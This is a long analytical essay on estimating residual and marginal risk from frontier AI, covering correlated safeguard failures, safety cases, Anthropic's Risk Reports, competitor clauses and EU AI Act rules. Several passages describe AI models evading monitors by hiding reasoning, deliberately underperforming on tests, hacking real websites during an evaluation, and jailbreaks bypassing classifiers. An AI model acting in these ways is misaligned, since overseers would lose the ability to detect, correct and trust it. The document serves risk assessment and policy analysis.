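Testing each safeguard alone would not show whether their misses coincide, because each can miss 10% of cases overall either way. Testing them together can reveal this quickly. If a common cause defeats all the safeguards in 5% of attempts, 60 attempts against the whole system have about a 95% chance of at least one getting through. Confirming the more favorable estimate takes many more attempts, since a team would need about 3,000 without a complete failure to be 95% confident that the system misses no more than one in 1,000. Both calculations assume that the test attempts resemble real ones, so neither test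 would reveal a weakness that both the designers and the testers overlooked.

The 5% can also represent doubt about the analysis. A reviewer who is 95% sure that the safeguards work as measured, and thinks they would otherwise stop nothing, gets the same 5 in 10,000. While that doubt remains, the reviewer cannot honestly report 1 in 100,000, however many filters the developer adds.

### From safeguard tests to an estimate

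*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, describes how the Forum's members test safeguards. Tests of single components locate specific weaknesses, for example by measuring how many dangerous requests a filter catches and how many of the requests it flags are actually dangerous. Tests of the combined system can reveal failures that appear only when the components interact. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, which makes the results more conservative.

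The Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to turn such results into estimates of residual risk. They model how much the safeguards reduce risk compared with having none. One input is how consistently the safeguards hold and how much effort it takes to get round them. The other is expert estimates, gathered through surveys or forecasting exercises, of how many adversaries there are, how skilled they are, and how much time and money they would spend.

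The modellers then use sensitivity analysis, changing one figure at a time to see how much the result changes. In the example with the common cause, raising one filter's miss rate from 5% to 20% raises residual risk by only about 3%. Raising the common cause from 1% to 10% of cases multiplies residual risk by nine, and raising the inherent risk from 0.2% to 5% a year multiplies it by 25. If the developer is unsure where the last two figures fall within those ranges, its estimate of residual risk runs from about 2 in 100,000 to 5 in 1,000. A more precise figure for the filter's miss rate would barely narrow that range.

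The method is sound, but the Forum gives no worked estimate and no rule for combining the inputs. The inherent risk also affects the result most, yet it depends on experts' estimates of the adversaries, which are the weaker evidence.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a fuller version of the method to cyberattacks. The researchers chose a set of attack scenarios and used data to estimate the risk from each one without AI. They then asked how AI changes the factors behind that risk, such as how often an attack succeeds. They used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks of hacking ability, as indicators. Human experts and language models both estimated what a given score would mean for each factor, so the researchers could compare the two sets of estimates.

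They combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which the value at one point can depend on the value at another. The network can represent a common cause directly. In the three-safeguard example, "shared weakness present" would be one point, and the failure of each safeguard would depend on it. The researchers then sampled from the network many times, drawing a value for every uncertain figure each time, which gave a spread of possible risks instead of a single number. From this they calculated the proportional increase in expected harm due to AI and the share of that increase that came from each factor, and identified the factors that contributed most to the uncertainty.

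The main advantage is that the estimate can change whenever a new AI model is scored. But someone still has to judge how a benchmark score translates into real crime. The risk model also estimates the risk that AI adds, so a developer would have to include how well its own safeguards work to get a figure for residual risk.

Biological weapons are harder to model, partly because attacks are rare and leave little data for a baseline. Anthropic also says it can't easily turn its models' strong biology scores into a level of risk, because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and testers have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

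### How a safety case carries the estimate

A safety case sets out the reasons for believing the inputs to a risk estimate. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and includes evidence for each, with an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For the three-safeguard example, the main claim might be that the scenario has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The smaller claims would be that the inherent risk is at most 1%, based on an expert survey, and that the safeguards together miss at most 6% of cases, based on tests of the whole system. The case would also list its assumptions, for instance that the filter runs on every way people can access the model.

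British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the practice. Aerospace engineers start the safety case at the beginning of design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because decisions throughout that process reduced the chance of failure, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Most safety cases for AI begin only once the model exists, and many amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none.

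Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that supports the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" with test results but no argument. A failed test attack shows only that the testers failed, so a safety case also has to explain why a criminal with more time would fail too. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this explanation, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, from the start of development. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't help a company that writes its safety case the week before a launch.

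Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing documents of this kind. In May 2025 it set out a threat model for chemical and biological weapons, its safeguards, the evidence that they worked, and an argument that they were sufficient. Later that year it published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of analysis that drew on hundreds of people and produced 60 pages covering nine pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Its stress-testing team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, accepted that rating but doubted some of the argument and evidence behind it.

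### What Anthropic's Risk Reports conclude

When Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports in February 2026, it said that they "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings are in words. The table shows the ratings from the first report and from August. The August rating for misalignment comes from Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and the other three August ratings come from a news story on Webull.

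| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

The clearest number for a safeguard concerns known weapons. Anthropic screens requests and answers with classifiers, separate models trained to block dangerous content. In 2025 it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known way to bypass them would be available on no more than 10–20% of days. In the formula, that percentage is the upper limit on the miss rate for one type of attacker, before accounting for the worse answers that attacker would get.

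Writing the number down let Anthropic check it. By February it knew of no such public jailbreak in more than six months and concluded that they were rare, although those it had found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. But the February report describes other routes to the same harm, including an attacker finding a private jailbreak, stealing the model, or abusing an account that Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic describes the likelihood of these other routes only in words such as "unlikely", so a reader can't add up the risks.

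According to a footnote in the February report, Anthropic would count a classifier outage in which dangerous questions got answers as somewhat worse than a period with a public jailbreak. It expected such outages to be rare. In August it disclosed that the classifiers had been off for eleven months on a channel used by contractors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, published by The Next Web, puts the number of people with access at about 50,000. Contractors may be much less likely than the public to attempt an attack, but this safeguard caught nothing on that channel. Testing how well the classifiers recognise dangerous text would not have revealed the fault, because they were not running there. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that the company then retroactively raised its earlier rating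 for known weapons.

The August report also makes a more formal argument about misalignment, which Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) goes through claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides this into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that appears nearly everywhere, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It then splits each part into a probability, an expected harm and the fraction left unmitigated. This is the formula above, but Anthropic fills it in with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

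Anthropic claims that the models probably can't reason and act in secret well enough to evade oversight, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this one is false. Such an ability would be a common cause of failure, as in the 5% example, because a model that could hide its reasoning might both pass the alignment tests and get past the monitors.

The monitoring figures show why the unmitigated fraction is hard to estimate. Anthropic's monitors flag suspicious actions, and a second stage removes false alarms before staff review the rest. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discards most of the real alarms. Because the stages work in sequence, their success rates multiply. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, the second stage keeps 45% of those, and staff act correctly on 90% of the rest, the system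 stops only about 36% of harmful actions.

Anthropic responds that a model would have to misbehave many times to do catastrophic damage and would probably get caught at least once. If each attempt has a 36% chance of being detected, the monitor would catch at least one of ten independent attempts about 99% of the time. But if the monitor can't recognise that type of action at all, ten attempts are no more likely to be detected than one. Mowshowitz doubts the argument for a related reason. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases, but Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

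### What outside reviewers said

METR has reviewed several of these documents with access to nonpublic material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in some places.

METR (2026) was much more critical of the February section on automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. An *Updated Review*, which took account of Anthropic's planned changes, still found the conclusion inadequately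 supported.

METR also argued in May that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. That criticism looks stronger now, because by August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic was saying that AI had made its own research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

There was no comparable outside review for August. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one, but The Next Web reports that it had not. GovAI values the reports' transparency but points out that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

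The ratings also have no fixed meaning. Two people who both put a risk at 1 in 1,000 could choose different words for it. Anthropic thought its misalignment argument probably still supported "very low" but chose "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" in one step of that argument, so the overall rating could hardly be lower. He would lean towards "medium", but concedes that without strict definitions the choice is a matter of feel. Threat definitions can also change. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report says Anthropic's models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

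### Whether the frameworks imply too much confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a broader criticism, based on a review of five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous, although each piece in the series represents the views of its named authors rather than the institute's.

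The main criticism is that developers list the dangers they can foresee and treat the combined risk of those dangers as the total. A framework should also estimate the chance that the developer fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, fails to detect one, or has no adequate safeguard for it, and should include each of these in the formula as a separate scenario. If a developer's listed scenarios add up to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and the chance of a disaster that nobody listed is 1 in 1,000, the unlisted disaster accounts for almost all of the risk.

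They also object to how companies describe test results. Google wrote about models that "pose" severe risks, but it could only know which models it had assessed as posing them. Tests set only a lower bound on what a model can do, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. They write that in cybersecurity, covering 99% of the ways in may stop only 1% of attacks, because attackers look for whatever the developer missed. That is an extreme case, but the reasoning holds for any adversary who can search for gaps, and it is a good reason to distrust miss rates measured on a fixed set of prompts.

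Some of this criticism is out of date. OpenAI now treats the abilities it elicits from a model as a lower bound on what the model can do, and Anthropic's August argument includes terms for unknown misalignment and for pathways outside its list. The central complaint still applies, because the companies have not put numbers on those terms. The essay suggests that this is deliberate, since an honest total might alarm investors and regulators. But the numbers could equally well be missing because they are hard to estimate, and the essay gives no direct evidence about motive.

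They propose publishing a number, even if it is a guess, and updating it. They cite NASA, which often publishes its estimated chances of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. But a guess can look like a measurement. A company could assume that its safeguards fail independently, announce a risk of 1 in 100,000, and be wrong by a factor of 50. Experts may not be much help with the inputs either. METR says its own research has shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's.

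These are reasons to publish the assumptions and the range along with the number. They are weaker reasons to replace the number with words, because a rating of "very low" can rest on the same unstated assumption of independence, and nobody can multiply it or test it. Anthropic's forecast of one day in five to ten was rough, but six months later the company could compare it with what had happened.

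Rough estimates are most useful for choosing between safeguards. In the example, a team that puts the inherent risk anywhere from 0.2% to 5% a year should spend its next month on the shared weakness rather than a fourth filter, because the inherent risk scales the residual risk equally under both options. Deciding whether to launch is harder. A residual risk estimate that runs from 2 in 100,000 to 5 in 1,000 can't show that a model is below a limit of 1 in 10,000, and a company that reported only the middle of the range would hide this uncertainty from whoever has to accept the risk.

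## How comparison with other models changes what counts as acceptable

A developer that cannot show its model's residual risk is below a limit can still ask how much risk the model adds to what already exists. This marginal risk, unlike residual risk, is assessed against a chosen baseline, such as the tools people had before modern AI or the models other companies already offer.

Suppose a model's residual risk, the risk that remains with its safeguards on, is a 5 in 10,000 chance a year that someone will use it in a deadly attack. If a rival already offers an equally capable model that every attacker would otherwise use, the new model causes no extra attacks and its marginal risk is zero. A company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have to hold the model back if the limit applied to residual risk, but could release it if the limit applied to marginal risk.

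Marginal risk is often easier to estimate than total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that catastrophes are rare and leave little evidence about their total probability, but researchers can compare two models without knowing that probability. Marginal risk also suits harms that existed before AI. For cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends limiting the increase that AI causes and stating it in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

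### Four baselines for one model

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the annual chance of the attack was 1 in 10,000 before modern AI, 3 in 10,000 once the company's previous model was available, and 5 in 10,000 after a rival released a stronger one. The company's new model would also put the chance at 5 in 10,000. That is an increase of 4 in 10,000 over the risk before modern AI, 2 in 10,000 over the risk with the company's previous model, and no increase over the risk with the rival's model.

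Ziosi and colleagues document developers using all three of these baselines, as well as a fourth, human performance. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of safety policies, found that developers do not consistently state whether their baseline includes the AI models already available.

A company can use two baselines for the same risk. OpenAI defines its middle tier for chemical and biological weapons by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world with only the best models of 2023. Because these dates are fixed, a competitor's release cannot make a dangerous ability look harmless. The company considers competitors later, when it decides which safeguards the ability requires.

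Other industries also compare risks, but usually against a higher standard. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An AI developer that cites a badly protected rival is comparing itself with something worse than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The nearest precedent they found is in biology, where one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

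Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk and give a false sense of safety. They class the difficulty of keeping risk comparable across developers as an implementation shortcoming rather than a lack of scientific consensus. If they are right, developers and standards bodies could agree on a baseline without waiting for better science.

### The competitor clauses

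By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk, according to Williams and colleagues. Some did so only implicitly. Microsoft, for example, considers how much its model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download.

Google attaches the fewest conditions to such comparisons. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It applies this reasoning to misuse but not to automated AI research or misalignment, although its option to match other companies' security covers every type of risk. Google doesn't promise to verify what a rival has done, to announce that it relied on the comparison, or to stay stricter than the rival. Stelling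 and colleagues lowered Google's score for defining its risk tolerance after version 3.0 of its framework formally allowed such comparisons to justify deployment.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the other developer's level, but they could still come close to it.

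Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decision through the Safety Advisory Group, which considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's three conditions apply to a change in the required safeguards, not to this routine judgement. A rival's carelessness could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

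### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception. If a competitor passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because Anthropic would add little to the risk by doing so. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

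The February 2026 rewrite went further by dropping the general commitment to keep absolute risk at acceptable levels. GovAI describes this as a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguards.

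Two commitments to delay remain, both for models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own model, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the change.

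If Anthropic concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if comparison with other models plays a major role in it. This takes the final decision away from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer in the cases where the temptation to blame competitors is greatest. The rule's weakness is that the executives who prepare the case for going ahead will probably be the first to judge whether the comparison's role is major, and they could describe the comparison as one consideration among several.

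### The case for looking at competitors

Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment is the best argument for marginal reasoning. It argues that if a careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

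A promise to pause can also distort a company's assessments. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger a ruinous delay, staff have a reason not to admit it. GovAI, in an analysis Williams co-wrote, was at first mostly negative about the change but came to prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. It already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and it thought that keeping both the promise and the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

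This is a good argument against one company stopping alone, but it provides much less support for weakening the safeguards on a model the company already offers. A filter for dangerous requests may use some computing power and annoy some legitimate users, but it rarely makes a company fall behind the frontier. The argument also depends on the assumption that competitors won't change their behaviour in response. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis relative to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but GovAI notes that a pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others, including governments, to act.

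### When weaker safeguards add no risk

Weaker safeguards leave total misuse unchanged only if would-be attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold.

Suppose 100 people a year want help with an attack. Forty know about a rival's unprotected model and can use it. The other 60 know only the company's own model, whose safeguards stop 95% of them. So 43 people get help, 40 from the rival's model and three from the company's. If the company removes its safeguards because the rival's model is already available, its decision more than doubles the number who get help, from 43 to 100.

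The argument is even weaker for accidents. A model that gives harmful medical advice does more damage as more people use it, so a second careless company adds to the harm done by the first. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

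A company also has to know how capable and well protected the rival's model is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, it had not yet determined whether its own model had definitely crossed the relevant threshold. Judging a rival's model is harder, because competitors keep some of their safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure is also likely to overrate its own precautions and underrate a rival's, and both errors make weaker safeguards seem acceptable.

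### Ten releases at 10% each

The total risk would rise even if every assessment were perfect. Suppose every developer allows a release to add up to 10% to the existing risk. The risk starts at 1 in 10,000 a year, and each release adds the full 10%.

| Releases | Risk per 10,000 a year | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.24 |
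| 20 | 6.73 | 0.61 |

If a rule lets each release add 10% to the total risk, including the risk from earlier releases, ten releases can multiply the original risk by about 2.6 (1.1^10) without breaking the rule. The tenth release can add more than twice as much risk as the first, which is one reason to state increases in absolute terms. Five developers releasing two models a year each could reach 2.6 times the original risk in one year.

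This is the most the rule permits. The actual risk could be lower if defences improve or if a new model replaces an old one instead of adding to it, but the rule doesn't require either. Developers can also easily get around the rule. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can shrink the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. A model that would add 21% breaks the 10% rule, but two successive releases that add 10% each reach the same total and comply.

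The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this kind of accumulation "risk creep". The alternative, a standard set at one date and never adjusted, is clear and consistent, but the Forum says it could handicap careful developers if others ignore it and doesn't account for threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open and says a common industry approach would help. As one option, it suggests that developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to do the same.

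Sharing information would make comparisons more accurate, but a promise to match the current baseline doesn't stop that baseline from falling. A limit on total risk would stop it. If everyone agreed that the risk must never exceed 1.1 in 10,000, the first release in the table would use up the whole allowance, and the next developer would have to offset any risk it added or wait. Someone would have to divide the allowance among competing companies, which no single developer can do. A company can adopt a marginal rule on its own, which probably explains much of the rule's appeal.

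### Whether anyone takes on the risk

*marginal risk is bs* bases its moral objection on an analogy to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. If poor security gives one laboratory a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, finding a second laboratory that is just as careless does not excuse the first. The post also argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total, which is still far too high if the total includes human extinction.

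A commenter replied that the marginal share could be much smaller. In the commenter's example, each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is about 89% with three developers and 86% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author accepted the correction, noting that a second cause of the same catastrophe adds no further harm.

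The correction is right about the arithmetic, but it strengthens the objection to marginal reasoning. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that its departure would cut the risk by less than three points. Those reductions add up to less than nine points, yet the risk would fall by 89 points if all three left, so their marginal assessments would leave out most of the danger.

Marginal reasoning can therefore pass responsibility to others without anyone agreeing to take it. The support agent's insurer agreed to pay part of each loss in return for a premium. A rival whose model serves as an excuse has agreed to nothing, has set no money aside and may be using the same excuse in return. The loss stays with the people exposed to it, whom nobody consulted. Anthropic's duty to acknowledge high absolute risk at least keeps the total risk on record, and OpenAI must announce when it relaxes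 its required safeguards, but neither requirement makes anyone responsible for paying for the harm.

Courts may not excuse a developer on the grounds that other models would have caused the same harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. A developer that introduced a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor could be in an even worse position, because it would struggle to claim that it had not foreseen the risk.

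## What laws and codes require about residual risk

Rules in the European Union, California and New York require developers to describe how they assess and reduce severe risks. None of them sets a limit on risk that a developer must meet whatever its competitors do. The EU's code of practice also tells developers not to proceed while a risk is unacceptable, but it lets each developer define "acceptable". None of these rules requires developers to insure their models or set money aside for victims.

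### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI inside medical devices, and another for the general-purpose models that many of those systems run on. The duty to judge residual risk applies only to high-risk systems.

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the risk remaining after the provider's measures, both for each hazard and overall, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. Since the duty falls on the provider, the provider judges first and regulators can dispute that judgment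 later.

The provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and then give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training. Insurance is not one of these steps, and it could not lower the residual risk anyway, because the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. If the support agent from the earlier example counted as high-risk, its owner would have to judge whether the full $1m a year of residual harm was acceptable, not just the $400,000 left after insurance.

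Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, if a hiring tool might put recruiters out of work and no design change could prevent that, the provider can leave that risk out of its assessment. The total residual risk that the provider judges may therefore be smaller than the total that other people bear.

The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. For the hiring tool, one threshold might be that error rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points in 95% of test samples. The provider chooses the figures, but a system can still clearly fail the test.

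These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, as 高 (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Legal scholars have disputed the wording since the Commission's first draft, which required that "any" residual risk be acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called that approach unworkable and supported amendments to add reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. The final text narrowed "any" to "relevant". *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets acceptable residual risk partly through a British safety principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company keeps reducing a risk until the next safeguard would cost far more than the harm it would prevent.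 The company would hire a reviewer who costs $50,000 a year and prevents $400,000 of harm, but not one who costs $5m and prevents $10,000. By itself, the principle sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous system could pass if nobody knew an affordable way to make it safer.

### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

Frontier developers mostly come under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely through products built on a model. Providers must test their models, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* does not mention residual or acceptable risk. Going by the wording alone, a company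 could reduce a risk slightly and claim to have mitigated it.

The rule on acceptance comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code. A provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

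Each signatory first defines risk tiers for every systemic risk it identifies. Four risks are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, although a company can add estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. A company may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four compulsory risks. OpenAI's decision to set no tiers yet for manipulation seems to conflict with this requirement.

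Like OpenAI's tiers, these tiers describe capability rather than the risk left after safeguards. The company must therefore state which safeguards each tier requires and explain why following the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The overall judgement matters when a model poses many small risks, since ten independent risks of 1 in 1,000 a year add up to about 1 in 100.

The company then adds a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty: changes in the model or its use, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that fail. Suppose it sets a tier at 70% on a test of hacking ability, expects better tools to add eight points after release, and has found that past models scored five points too low on its tests. It should treat a model that scores 57% as having reached the tier. It should also allow for its filter doing worse in use than in testing. If the filter missed 1%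 of dangerous requests in tests, for example, the company might plan for it to miss 5%. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no minimum.

Signatories may proceed with development, release or use only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. Google's framework does not require such a finding for further development. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

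The Code also restricts comparisons with other models. A company can skip some steps for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The company must also know enough about its design and safeguards, so a rival's closed model would rarely qualify. Finally, there must be no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, which should rule out a rival's reckless model. The Code is more lenient on security, where a company need not follow the rules against theft for a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

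### What developers must report

Before release, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable. It must describe the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and how the signatory made its decision, including any influence from outside evaluators.

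The Code also requires companies to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. No other provision in these laws and codes comes as close to requiring inherent and residual risk side by side. The comparison would help the AI Office recognise a dangerous model that depends on a single filter. However, the Code accepts estimates in words, so a company could report that its safeguards reduce a risk from "critical" to "moderate" without saying how likely either is.

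Companies must update the report when something materially undermines their justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

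The Code also suggests dividing responsibility for risk within a company. The executive who runs research or products can own the risk, but a different executive, with no responsibility for either, should monitor how the company manages it. This arrangement gives some protection against commercial pressure, although the Code does not specify who must make the final decision to accept a risk.

### Whether the AI Office can reject a developer's limit

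Under the Code, the developer sets the criteria for acceptable residual risk in its own framework. It must finalise that framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, which makes it harder to choose a limit to fit a test result. The developer can still change the criteria later if it records how and why.

The AI Office receives the framework but doesn't have to approve it. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the office could still decide that a company with a very lax limit has failed to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55.

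The Commission has had the power to act on such a disagreement since August 2, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk after consulting a board of member states, and the Commission can request access to the model and its source code. *Article 93* allows the Commission to request safeguards if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15m (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

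The Commission's powers are better suited to rejecting a dangerous model than to rejecting a lax risk limit. Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, but that clause does not mention Article 55. A company whose limit looked too generous on paper could argue that the Commission must evaluate a model and find a serious concern before it can act. The Commission could reply that it can fine the company for breaching Article 55 regardless. Neither Article 93 nor Article 55 specifies what level of risk the Commission should apply instead.

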